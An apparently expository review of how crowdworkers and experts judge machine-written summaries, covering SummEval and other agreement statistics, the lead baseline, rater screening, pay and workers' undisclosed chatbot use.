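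Lack of expertise may not have been responsible, because the workers also had a different task. They saw reference summaries instead of the source articles, and they read a warning that their work would be rejected if their scores deviated from other workers' averages. The warning was meant to encourage care, but it also gave workers a reason to choose scores near the average they expected, which would shrink the differences between systems' scores.

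Some workers were probably not reading much. Gillick and Liu rejected nearly 30% of the tasks because workers finished them in under 25 seconds, often giving 10s throughout. A worker would have to read 720 words a minute to finish two references and a summary of about 100 words each in 25 seconds, so the cut-off caught only the most obvious cases. Raising the payment from 7 to 10 cents a task led to more rejected work. The experiment is good evidence against this inexpensive procedure, but weaker evidence about what crowdworkers can do.

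### The SummEval ratings

SummEval avoided the most obvious of these problems by giving its five crowdworkers and three experts the same source articles, instructions and summaries. The experts had all written about summarization. Fabbri and colleagues recruited crowdworkers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who had completed at least 10,000 approved tasks, and paid them about $12 an hour.

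Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the workers and 0.41 for the experts, so the experts at first agreed with each other slightly less than the workers did. After a second round, the experts' alpha was 0.71. Later papers often cite this figure as evidence that the expert ratings are good, so it matters how the second round worked.

If one expert's score was more than two points away from another's, and the other two experts were within a point of each other, the outlying expert had to reconsider. If scores differed by more than two points in any other pattern, all three reconsidered. The experts could see one another's first-round scores and discussed contested cases. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this could pull scores toward the first-round average, and say they encouraged the experts to remain critical.

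This procedure was almost certain to raise alpha, which here used squared differences. If three experts give a summary 5, 5 and 2, the squared differences between the pairs are 0, 9 and 9, which add up to 18. If the third expert moves to 4, they become 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 2. The new score may well be better, since the third expert may have missed something. But the experts' alpha was 0.41 when they judged independently and reached 0.71 only after a second round, which the workers never had.

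Agreement between the groups was worse. Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's scores for each summary and found a correlation close to 0 between the two sets of averages. With 1,600 summaries, the margin of error is only about 0.05 either way. These workers also seem not to have had the partial success that Gillick and Liu's workers had. The experts' average coherence scores ranged from 2.28 for the worst system to 4.18 for the best, so workers who could only recognize the better systems should still have produced a positive correlation.

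Random error can't explain this if the alphas are right. Treating alpha as the reliability of one judge's score, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *n* judges:

reliability of average = *n* × alpha / (1 + (*n* − 1) × alpha)

This comes to 0.83 for five workers and 0.88 for three experts after the second round. Two averages that reliable should correlate at about 0.85 (the square root of 0.83 × 0.88) if they measure the same thing, or at 0.75 using the experts' first-round alpha. So either the workers consistently judged something different from what the experts judged, or something went wrong in collecting or processing one set of scores. The second possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it is strange for two groups reading the same texts to give completely independent scores.

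The table shows how far apart the groups' ratings were for five of the published example summaries. Each score is an average over all four aspects. The first three summaries are about the Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover.

| Summary | Experts | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and well-written account of the fall | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Account stating that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover" | 3.3 | 3.5 |
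| Account with the repeated "camera" | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Reference about a footballer, ending with a link to other news | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Reference about "the incident" over the Baltic Sea that never explains what happened | 2.3 | 3.8 |

The workers gave their highest average rating to the summary that the experts liked least. They gave the football reference 4.4 for relevance, compared with the experts' 2.3, although it included a prompt to click for more Manchester United news. The manhole cover in the second summary is a plain factual error. The experts gave that summary 2.0 for consistency, and the workers gave it 3.4. The experts were right in these cases by any reasonable reading of the instructions. But the examples don't show how often the experts were right, because Fabbri and colleagues picked them to illustrate the disagreement.

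### What researchers did with the results

Most users of SummEval now ignore the crowdworkers' scores. Son, Park and colleagues (2022), in *HaRiM+*, plotted the released scores and also saw no relation between the crowdworkers' averages and the experts'. They tested their automatic measure against the expert scores alone, which they describe as the usual practice. A claim that a measure "agrees with human judgment" on SummEval therefore usually means that it agrees with three experts who had discussed their most serious disagreements.

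Siledar and colleagues cited both experiments as reasons to have master's students, instead of crowdworkers, rate summaries of product reviews. They also adopted a second round, in which the students discussed and reconsidered any ratings that differed by two points or more.

Other comparisons suggest that the gap between crowdworkers and experts depends on what they are asked. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a 2020 study which found that crowdworkers could judge most aspects of text quality if researchers interpreted the results with care, but that experts were needed to judge whether a text was useful and avoided redundancy. Crowdworkers also came much closer to expert scores when Shapira and colleagues asked them only whether a summary conveyed particular facts.

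Crowdworkers selected by screening can agree with each other, but they may not judge summaries as experts would. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) screened 200 workers with two rounds of tests. Those who passed then rated how much of a reference each summary covered, and how much of each summary the reference covered. The eight who finished reached an agreement (alpha) of 0.53, compared with 0.08 for workers who had not taken the tests. On a sample of 50 questions, however, their median scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with the experts' scores. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive.

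### English teachers and crowdworkers on the same stories

All of these comparisons of summaries use the experts' opinion as the standard, so they can't show workers doing better than experts. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had a partial check that didn't depend on expert opinion. They collected ratings of stories by people and by GPT-2, an early language model whose stories often strayed from the prompt. Judges who could tell good stories from bad should have preferred the human ones on average.

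The stories responded to 200 prompts from a Reddit writing forum and were at most 150 words long. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on four aspects. The experts were three English teachers, who rated all the human stories and, a week later, all of GPT-2's. Nobody told them that a machine had written the second set. Each cell in the table gives the average for human stories, followed by the average for GPT-2's. Different workers rated the human stories on each of three days, so the first column gives a range.

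| | Workers, one story at a time | Workers, both stories together | Teachers, one story at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grammar** | 3.86–4.00 / 3.94 | 3.83 / 3.82 | 4.50 / 4.56 |
| **Coherence** | 3.92–4.11 / 3.82 | 3.83 / 3.39 | 4.38 / 3.73 |
| **Relevance to prompt** | 3.46–3.71 / 3.44 | 3.49 / 2.70 | 3.82 / 2.54 |
| **Likability** | 3.37–3.73 / 3.42 | 3.48 / 2.99 | 3.69 / 2.96 |

Workers who saw one story at a time barely distinguished human stories from GPT-2's, and on some days they seemed to like GPT-2's slightly more. The teachers clearly preferred the human stories on everything except grammar, where GPT-2 did well. When workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together, they also preferred the human one, by about two thirds of the teachers' margin, so they could evidently see the difference even though their separate ratings did not show it.

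Agreement between judges was similar in the two groups, so it would not have shown which group to trust. On the human stories, the teachers' agreement (alpha) was 0.19 for grammar, 0.14 for coherence and 0.25 for relevance, compared with 0.21, 0.14 and 0.27 for the first day's workers. All three teachers gave the same score more often than the workers did, but many of the teachers' scores were near the top of the scale, so more of those matches could be due to chance. The teachers' average ratings still separated the two kinds of story, because averaging 600 ratings per aspect leaves little random error.

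Many workers rushed, but Amazon's records didn't show it. Workers can accept several tasks at once and do them one after another, and the recorded time for each task includes the wait before they start it. One worker had an average recorded time of 360 seconds per story but actually took 22. About 42% of ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. On the second day, removing these workers' ratings raised the coherence score of the human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' score of 4.38.

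The groups differed in how much they practiced the task as well as in expertise. Each teacher rated 400 stories, while most workers rated one or two. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on how to use the scale, so most workers stopped before they could have reached that point.

Karpinska and colleagues also had two of the teachers discuss 60 cases where their ratings differed most, which gives some idea of what may have happened in SummEval's second round. Before the discussion, the teachers rated the stories again without seeing their earlier scores, and in about 20% of cases one of them disagreed with their own first rating. After discussion they agreed on 80% of the stories, and the remaining differences came from how strict each teacher was. At least some of the changes experts make in a second round are therefore corrections of their own mistakes rather than concessions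 to a colleague.

SummEval had only one panel of experts, so nobody could check whether another panel would have reached the same conclusions. Karpinska and colleagues checked their own first panel's conclusions by hiring three more certified teachers through the freelance site Upwork. The new teachers also rated the human-written stories higher for coherence, relevance and likability, and they agreed with each other more than the first three had. Rating 200 stories cost $144 with crowdworkers, $187.50 with the first teachers and $262.50 with the teachers from Upwork.

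## Why the two groups differ, and whether experts are the right standard

The crowdworkers in these experiments usually differed from the experts in more than expertise. Gillick and Liu's workers earned a few cents per task, read two reference summaries instead of ten articles, and got little explanation of what the scores meant. Any of these differences might explain why they ranked the lead baseline first of eight systems when NIST's assessors ranked it sixth. The lead baseline is a good test case because three other groups of judges, including a panel of experts, also scored it, and all three preferred it to human reference summaries.

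### The lead baseline in four studies

For OpenAI's first summarization project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), groups of three labelers from Scale AI compared the first three sentences of a text with its reference summary. The majority preferred the copied sentences for 89% of news articles and 97% of Reddit posts. The researchers concluded that the labelers were not judging the kind of quality the researchers had in mind. The labelers had been told to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy, but not copying, and they could work quickly by mainly checking whether the sentences came from the article.

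OpenAI trained its labelers more thoroughly in 2020, but they still rated the copied openings of news articles above the references, at 6.23 versus 5.54 out of 7. This time the researchers checked a sample of the judgments. In 20 of 143 cases, labelers had scored the opening at least three points higher than the reference, while in only 7 had they favored the reference by a similar margin. Without those 20 cases, the 0.69-point gap would have been about 0.5 points smaller.

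In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, which the dataset omits. In 10, the reference added information not in the article. The researchers read the labelers' explanations and found their judgments reasonable. The check was not blind and covered only the largest differences, but it makes carelessness an unlikely explanation. Readability is also unlikely to explain the result, since the news instructions told labelers to give less weight to how smoothly the sentences read.

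SummEval's three experts also scored the copied openings above the references on every aspect. The gap was largest for coherence (4.16 against 3.26) and smallest for fluency (4.94 against 4.79). Fabbri and colleagues found that the experts treated links and teasers in the references as invented content.

The TAC experts' low ranking of the baseline does not contradict these results, because the tasks differed. Journalists usually put the main facts first, so the opening of a single article is close to a summary of it. A TAC summary had to cover ten articles and meet a stated need. For one topic, the summary had to describe the broadcaster Peter Jennings's lung cancer and its effects. The opening of the most recent article draws on only one of the ten and may not address the need.

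Preferring copied openings is therefore not necessarily a sign of careless judging, since it can be the right choice when there is only one article and the reference summary is poor. That doesn't explain the crowdworkers' ranking in 2010, when the opening was a weak summary.

The judges who marked references down for added information may also have been too strict, because some of what looks invented to someone who has only the article is accurate background. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* reports automatic fact checks of human and model summaries on five datasets. When the checks accepted only facts found in the source, human summaries scored below the average of five models on one of them, a science news dataset. Their scores recovered when the checks also accepted facts from outside sources.

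### Haste and pay

Hasty workers add noise, which pulls every system's average toward the same value. Dai and colleagues describe what looks like an extreme case, in which Gao and Wan had five crowdworkers score summaries from 14 summarizers on a scale of 1 to 5. People clicking at random would average 3, and the averages for factual consistency ranged from 3.206 for the worst system to 3.400 for the best, a result Gao and Wan did not believe.

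But the lead baseline would not rank above seven other systems because of noise alone. Hurried workers would also have to rely on a shortcut that favors it, such as judging a summary by how well it reads. The 2019 labelers may have used copying as a similar shortcut.

Paying crowdworkers more does not seem to solve the problem. Gillick and Liu got worse work when they raised the rate, and they suggest that the lower rate attracted people who cared less about money and were willing to take more time. They compared only two rates, which is weak evidence for that theory. Still, SummEval's workers earned about $12 an hour, and their scores did not correlate with the experts'.

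Even attentive workers can miss errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, paid crowdworkers a median of more than £13 an hour to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. As an attention check, they included some responses that answered a different prompt. Workers scored these below the genuine response more than 97% of the time, yet they missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found. The check rules out random clicking, but not shallow reading, because a summary of the wrong article is obvious at a glance.

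### Readability and confident writing

Gillick and Liu suggested that amateurs may care more about readability than experts do, or may find it easier to judge than content. The workers' scores fit the first explanation fairly well. They gave the lead baseline the highest score for language (7.78) but only the fourth highest for content (6.56), so they did not assume that the best-written summaries had the best content. Averaging each system's language and content scores reproduces the workers' overall ranking, except that system A and the lead baseline, which were 0.03 points apart, swap places.

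The workers may therefore have noticed that the baseline's content was ordinary and given readability equal weight. However, the baseline's content score was not significantly lower than system A's, so they may just as well have been unsure about the content and relied on the language instead.

Other crowdworkers have distinguished coherence from overall quality. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, they scored two models above human writers for coherence, but ranked the human summary above a model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the comparison. It may have helped that they also rated informativeness and faithfulness. Hosking and colleagues found that people who first checked responses for specific errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely.

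Raters find a confident tone harder to discount. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up online, marked factual errors in the responses, and the three researchers carefully checked a subset. The table shows the percentage of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

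| Tone of the response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the fewest errors (2.2%) in the tone where the researchers found the most (24.6%). The researchers checked only about 60 responses per tone, so their figure could be anywhere from about 15% to 37%, and they knew what they were testing. Even so, the workers' figure is far below that range. This means that a fluent, confident false statement in a summary may barely lower a system's score from crowdworkers.

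The mismatched responses also test for the halo effect, which the SummEval data could not confirm or rule out. A response to the wrong prompt is irrelevant, but it should be as factually accurate as any other and no more repetitive. Workers did not mark more repetition in these responses, but they marked more factual errors and self-contradictions. They seem to have decided that the responses were bad and then assumed that they contained errors.

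### Unclear definitions

Gillick and Liu's workers saw an explanation of each score only if they held the mouse over its name. SummEval gave experts and crowdworkers the same instructions, but the experts had already encountered terms such as "coherence" in their own research.

The instructions could be ambiguous. Dai and colleagues point out that SummEval defined consistency as whether the facts in the summary match the article, but also told judges to consider whether the summary reproduces all the facts accurately. A summary consisting of one correct fact meets the first requirement and arguably fails the second, so two careful judges could give it very different scores.

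Experts need to learn definitions too. For *PERCS* (2025), a dataset of biomedical summaries for different kinds of reader, medical experts practiced on 32 summaries over two rounds. Medical knowledge alone did not tell them how to distinguish the kinds of error, so they met to agree on what the error labels meant before reviewing the rest of the 2,000 summaries.

Vague questions may cause much of the disagreement, since Liu and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed much more about whether a summary conveyed a particular fact than about how well it covered the article. But vagueness poorly explains the near-zero correlation in SummEval, because people who misunderstand "coherence" should still tend to give good summaries higher scores than bad ones.

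### Missing source texts

Judges who can't see the source may miss invented facts, but this does little to explain why the 2010 workers liked the lead baseline. They had two reference summaries, which should have made it easier to see what the opening of one article left out.

Raters may not use the source article even when they are given it. SummEval's workers had the article and agreed with the experts even less than Gillick and Liu's workers did. Liu and colleagues found that ratings from people who had not seen the article almost perfectly predicted ratings from people who had.

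References also cause problems. Dai and colleagues cite a study by Zhuang and others in which people scored a summary lower when a reference appeared beside it, even a false one. But they also cite Koto and others, who argue that relevance is hard to judge without a reference because judges have to compose their own summary in their heads. Experts may be better at this, though none of these experiments tested it.

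### Readers who want different things

Some disagreement may reflect real differences in taste. *Evaluation of Summarization Systems across Gender, Age, and Race* (Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2021) attributes crowdworkers' divergent scores to social differences and rejects the view that such scores make them unfit to judge summaries. In the study, US crowdworkers chose between summaries that two systems, TextRank (2004) and MatchSum (2020), made by copying sentences from Wikipedia biographies, though some chose neither. MatchSum scores much higher on ROUGE.

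| Judges | Chose TextRank | Chose MatchSum |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48.1% | 45.4% |
| Women 30 and over | 37.9% | 56.5% |
| Men under 30 | 39.6% | 53.1% |
| Men 30 and over | 39.7% | 51.1% |

Black judges under 30 also chose TextRank more often, by 49.0% to 43.1%. TextRank included the biography's first sentence in more than half of its summaries, twice as often as MatchSum, and including that sentence was one of the best predictors of both groups' choices. Jørgensen and Søgaard suggest that these readers wanted a sentence to introduce the subject. If so, a preference for opening sentences can reflect a sensible need.

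The numbers are too weak to support the reported claim that both groups significantly preferred TextRank. Women under 30 supplied at most about 750 of the roughly 2,000 ratings, and a 2.7-point lead in a sample that size could easily be chance. The gap of about 9 points between these women and everyone else is more convincing, though it could come from a few individuals if some workers rated many biographies.

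Differences of this size can hardly explain the 2010 results. Gillick and Liu's workers disagreed with each other nearly three quarters as much as they would have if they had scored at random. Social differences may have contributed, but most of this disagreement looks like noise.

### The case for experts

The best argument for experts is that some questions have right answers. A rater who misses an invented fact has made a mistake rather than expressed a different taste, and would probably change their score if someone pointed it out. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the researchers found many errors that crowdworkers missed. SummEval's experts also caught the manhole-cover error, and Karpinska and colleagues' English teachers could tell human stories from GPT-2's without seeing them side by side.

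Experts are also more likely to apply the criteria the researcher intended. This matters when a study asks about one aspect of a summary, such as factual accuracy, and a judge's general impression would distort the answer. This argument for using experts as the standard is weaker when the experts are the researchers themselves, as in Hosking and colleagues' study, because agreement with them then partly measures how well judges guessed what the researchers meant.

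### Disagreement among specialists

Experts are few, and they disagree with each other more than their use as a standard suggests. SummEval's three experts agreed with each other slightly less than the crowdworkers did, until the experts saw each other's scores. In OpenAI's 2019 project, the researchers picked the same summary out of four only about 60% of the time. In 2020, they agreed on about 65% of the hardest two-way comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the cases, so they could resolve many of their differences, although discussion can also make people give in.

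Specialists in a subject disagree too. Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, chose a single field because clinicians had agreed poorly in their earlier work. Ten specialists, with an average of almost 22 years in medicine, each wrote a short summary of the research on a different clinical question. Three language models answered the same ten questions. Each specialist then judged all four summaries for each of five questions that colleagues had answered, without knowing who had written each summary.

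The judges preferred the specialist's summary in 26 of 50 cases and correctly identified it in 32, both well above the 12.5 expected from guessing. Still, they preferred a model's summary almost half the time. On average, the specialists' summaries scored 9.14 out of 10 for correctness, and those by the best model, Anthropic's Sonnet, scored 9.12. The gap in usefulness was wider (8.14 against 7.34) but not quite statistically significant. The models wrote these summaries in early 2025, so current models might do better.

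The split in preferences is weak evidence of disagreement, because the specialists' summaries may simply have been better on some questions than on others. The reasons they gave are more revealing:

- One judge asked why a sentence cited three references when any one would do. Another objected to two paragraphs that took all their facts from a single reference.
- Some took an absence of mistakes as a sign of a human author, while others expected people to make grammatical errors.
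- One correctly identified the specialist's summary but thought GPT-4o's might be more useful, because it gave dosing ranges.
- One wanted a general approach to the problem and marked a summary down for concentrating on treatment.

Lozano and colleagues gave everyone a detailed rubric that deducted a point for each flaw. Some specialists complained that it took too long to use and left out what mattered, such as the quality of the references. More training in the rubric would not settle these disagreements about what a doctor needs from a summary.

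### Whose judgment counts

Most studies of news summaries choose experts for their experience with summarization or language processing. Dai and colleagues argue that these experts look for the errors that interest developers, and that the people who write and read summaries in practice should have more say in judging them. For instance, a summary made of bullet points run together scores badly for coherence but may be fine on a news site. A summary of a medical consultation may be clear to the doctor but useless to the patient.

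Neither group is the right standard for everything. A careful person can tell whether a summary contradicts its source by reading both, so the best judges of this are people who take the time and know what to look for. They need not be summarization researchers, although a medical text may require a doctor. What is important or useful depends on the reader, so a researcher's opinion about it has no special authority unless the summaries are for researchers. SummEval's experts fit this division, since they still disagreed most about relevance and coherence after their second round.

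Readers' preferences are not enough either, since people can like a summary that is confident but false. Dai and colleagues recommend finding out who will read the summaries and what decisions they will make, then measuring how the summaries affect those decisions as well as how readers rate them. For example, a doctor's choice of dose would reveal an error that the doctor's rating missed. Such tests cost more than ratings, and none of the experiments that compared crowdworkers with experts included one.

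When judges still disagree, averaging their scores discards information. In Jørgensen and Søgaard's data, a majority vote would make MatchSum the winner and hide that young women were evenly split. Hosking and colleagues point to jury learning, a method by Gordon and others for building dissenting opinions into a model. They also cite work on sentence similarity judgments that treats variation between judges as a sign that an example is complex.

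*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* suggests that a judge could describe what is wrong with each summary or offer a correction, instead of choosing the better one. Two people who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both faults are real.

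## Finding judges who can do the work

Whether a study needs ordinary readers or specialists, its judges must read the texts and understand the questions. To find such people, researchers filter candidates by their platform records, include questions with known answers, test candidates on the task itself, and sometimes train them first.

### Approval ratings and other platform records

The easiest way to screen crowdworkers is to filter them by information the platform already has. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used a typical set of filters on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. Its crowdworkers had to live in the United States or the United Kingdom, speak English as a first language, have attended some college and have an approval rating of at least 95%. Filters for location and language remove people who would struggle with the text, if workers' profiles are truthful. An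 approval rating is the percentage of a worker's past submissions that requesters accepted, so setting a minimum should remove people whose bad work requesters have noticed.

Requesters accept almost everything, so a worker could break the rules many times and keep a nearly perfect approval rating. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examined 712,930 Prolific submissions from 408 workers who had shared their ChatGPT histories. Requesters approved 99.6% of the submissions in which ChatGPT had helped with an answer and 99.7% of the rest. They also approved all 60 submissions in which workers had used ChatGPT even though the instructions clearly prohibited AI.

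The same approval rating can also mean different things on different platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones on both Prolific and Mechanical Turk (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They paid the same on both and required an approval rating above 98%. They flagged 8% of the Prolific participants as probable users of a language model, compared with 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. Only about 50 people took the survey on each platform, but the gap in probable language model use is far too large to be chance.

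A long record of approved work doesn't guarantee that a crowdworker can judge summaries well. SummEval's crowdworkers had each completed at least 10,000 approved tasks, but their scores were unrelated to the experts'.

Mechanical Turk also gives some workers a "Master's" qualification, which requesters can require. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested how well these workers detected errors. Judges saw a summary of a science fiction story with one clause highlighted and decided whether the story supported that clause. The researchers had altered half of the clauses, for example by swapping a name or adding a negation. They gave the same kind of test to Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience.

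| Judges | Accuracy | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, Master's qualification and approval above 90% | 62% | 0.15 |
| Upwork, professional writing experience | 90% | 0.71 |

Guessing would give 50%. Hiring more workers with the Master's qualification would be expensive, because even if their errors were independent, matching one freelancer would take a majority vote of about 27 of them. The comparison doesn't show that writing experience made the difference, since the freelancers also went through interviews and earned at least $15 an hour. But it is good evidence that the Master's qualification doesn't identify people who can check a summary against a long text.

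### Attention checks and time limits

An attention check catches people who click at random by including a question that anyone who reads it will get right, such as an instruction in the middle of the text to choose a particular answer. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang and colleagues admitted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rating of at least 99%. Even so, 62 of the first 200 failed the attention check. Of the 138 who passed, only 26 judged the test summaries well enough to qualify, so passing was weak evidence that a worker could do the task.

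Time limits catch people who submit before they could have finished reading, but they don't reliably identify careful workers. Karpinska and colleagues found that recorded times can include waiting, and people who work slowly can still be careless. Zhang and colleagues tried a time filter on 276 workers who had taken no test. They kept the 25 who had spent long enough to read the texts and had completed at least three tasks, but agreement hardly changed from its original 0.08.

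Time limits don't catch people who use chatbots either. The people Xu and Malkin suspected of using them took a median of about 10 minutes on the survey, compared with about 6 for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant.

### From 200 workers to eight

Zhang and colleagues wanted a pool of reliable judges they could call on repeatedly. The table shows how many of their 200 workers remained after each step.

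| Step | What workers had to do | Workers left |
|---|---|---|
| Platform filters | Meet the requirements for location, experience and approval | 200 |
| Attention check | Follow a highlighted instruction | 138 |
| Qualification task | Judge three summaries on six aspects, with at most one mistake | 26 |
| Endurance task | Rate 40 summaries of ten articles | 12 |
| Real task | Compare 120 summaries with references | 8 |

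The qualification task began with training. Workers read definitions of the six aspects with good and bad examples, then restated the instructions in their own words. They then answered yes or no for each aspect of the three summaries, and the researchers compared these answers with their own. Eight workers made no mistakes and 18 made one.

The endurance task took about an hour and had no answer key, so anyone who finished it passed. It therefore tested willingness more than ability. Seven of the 26 workers never started and seven more dropped out. One of the 12 who finished submitted most of the work in less time than it takes to read the articles at 130 words a minute. That is a slow pace for silent reading, so this worker may still have read them. But the worker also agreed poorly with the others, and excluding that worker raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.45. Three researchers who did the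 same task reached an alpha of only 0.20.

The eight workers who finished the real task, which used a scale of 1 to 5, agreed with each other far more than untested workers did (alpha of 0.53 against 0.08). Recruitment cost $514 in wages and fees, or $42.80 for each of the 12 workers who passed both tests.

The workers agreed with one another, but their scores had almost no correlation with the experts' (0.03). In one case, the reference was about how rarely chief executives avoid the press, and the summary said only "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." The workers' median score was 5, meaning that the reference contained everything in the summary, while the experts' was 1. In another case, two sentences about red panda cubs were identical except that one said "on the Isle of Man" and the other said "in." The workers rated how much of one sentence the other covered as 2, and the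 experts rated it as 5.

Zhang and colleagues draw no conclusion from that correlation because its confidence interval is so wide. But ten questions would produce an interval that wide, and they sampled 50. For 50 questions, the usual formula gives roughly −0.25 to 0.31, which would rule out even moderately good agreement. GPT-4's scores on the same questions correlated at 0.83 with the experts', so the questions had answers that a careful reader could find.

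The most likely weakness is that the tests did not cover the final task. Workers qualified by giving yes-or-no judgments of a summary against an article, and nobody checked whether they understood the new question about overlapping information. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a correctness check to the endurance task.

Other ways of choosing workers did no better. Eight people from CloudResearch, a service that vets crowdworkers, agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.51, but their scores correlated at 0.08 with the experts'. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 people recruited through CloudResearch labeled texts for political research and agreed less with the original human coders than language models did.

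Zhang and colleagues also tried to identify good workers after the work was done, using MACE, a statistical model that estimates each worker's competence from everyone's answers. The strictest setting raised alpha to 0.75, but alpha was bound to rise because the method selects workers partly for their agreement. That setting also kept under 8% of the workers and left 12 of the 30 tasks with no judgments.

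### Training workers on expert examples

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *SNAC*, trained crowdworkers to find breaks in the story in machine-written summaries of books and films, each 35 or 40 sentences long. The training used the same task the workers would later do. When the researchers first asked three experienced workers to rate each summary's overall coherence from 1 to 5, agreement (alpha) was only 0.19.

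They then divided the summaries into passages of two to four sentences and defined specific errors for workers to mark. A character might appear without introduction, for example, or the scene might change abruptly. The training had four steps:

1. The three researchers, all of whom had published on summarization, marked about 700 errors in ten book summaries.
2. Workers with experience of similar projects marked two of those ten summaries, for a payment of $12.
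3. The researchers compared each worker's marks with their own and sent individual feedback. Workers differed most over abrupt scene changes and over which events needed more explanation.
4. The researchers gave workers a complete expert-marked summary to consult.

Eleven workers joined the main project, where three people marked each of 150 summaries. Their alpha was 0.69 on whether a passage contained any coherence error, compared with 0.90 for the researchers. They agreed well on unintroduced characters (0.69) but poorly on missing references to earlier events (0.10), where the researchers reached only 0.25. Because the training came with a simpler and more specific task, the study can't show how much each contributed to the improvement over 0.19.

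Comparing trainees with experts also helped Goyal and colleagues decide how to combine the trainees' answers. The errors that trainees marked were usually real, but each trainee missed many. The researchers kept every error that any of the three had marked, because a majority vote would have discarded real ones.

Breaking up the task can help skilled judges too. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna and colleagues had freelancers either rate the factual accuracy of a whole summary or mark each clause as accurate or not, and then averaged the clause judgments into a score. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between judges was 14.0 for whole summaries and 7.8 for the clause method. Some of that difference comes from averaging, and different people did the two versions. The clause method takes longer, but scoring a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as scoring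 all of them (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89).

### An entrance test set by experts

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* used experts to set the standard and crowdworkers to do most of the judging. Five people with doctorates, in subjects from Chinese literature to EU law, each took 20 source texts in their own field and rated six summaries of each text on the study's four aspects. Candidates from Prolific then rated the same summaries. To qualify, their scores had to correlate with the expert's at 0.65 or more on all four aspects. Of 787 candidates, 167 (21%) passed.

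The platform filter was looser than usual, requiring an approval rating of at least 85%, so selection depended mainly on the test. The test also avoided the main weakness of *A Needle in a Haystack*, because candidates qualified by doing exactly the work they would do later.

After hiring judges, the researchers repeated 5% of the samples to see whether judges gave the same answers twice. They recalculated alpha after every 20 samples and reminded judges of the instructions when it fell below 0.70. They also excluded anyone whose correlation with the other judges dropped below 0.60. The final alphas, between 0.70 and 0.84, are high for ratings of summaries, partly because the researchers excluded people who disagreed with the other judges.

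These judges usually preferred the human summaries to the models'. The models might have seen the public references in training, so the researchers also had 81 crowdworkers write 120 new summaries without AI. The human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five datasets, but only by 0.03 to 0.09 points on a five-point scale. The models date from spring 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

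The entrance test may have influenced the main result. One of the six summaries of each text was a human reference, so a candidate who liked the models' summaries much more than the expert did was less likely to pass. Each field had one expert, so the test may have selected judges who shared that expert's taste as well as their care. Five language models that didn't take the test also picked the human summaries in 70% to 95% of comparisons, so it is less likely that the test created the judges' preference for them.

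### What pay can and cannot do

There is little evidence that higher pay by itself produces better judgments. Gillick and Liu got worse work when they raised their rate, and Xu and Malkin's two groups differed enormously though both earned $15 an hour. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on better-paid submissions, even after adjusting for length. Better-paid studies may involve harder work, so this doesn't show that money encourages cheating. A proper test would randomly assign similar workers to different rates, which none of these studies did.

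How researchers pay judges may matter as well as how much. A fixed price per item rewards speed. Krishna and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $20 an hour for the time they actually took, including up to an hour of overrun, so nobody lost money by reading to the end. Zhang and colleagues paid $1 for their qualification task, or about $2 an hour, and most people who took it earned nothing more. Careful readers with better options may well have skipped it.

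Low prices can also be misleading. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) paid crowdworkers $40.98 per 100 examples to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. The study had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 workers but still paid them, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75. They were also right more often than crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English (80.8% against 68.5%), though the student sample was too small for the difference to be significant.

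### Workers who submit chatbot output as their own

A worker who passes every test can still use a chatbot to do the job. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) gave the first well-known estimate of how common this is. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize abstracts, then looked for AI use with keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognize machine-written text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

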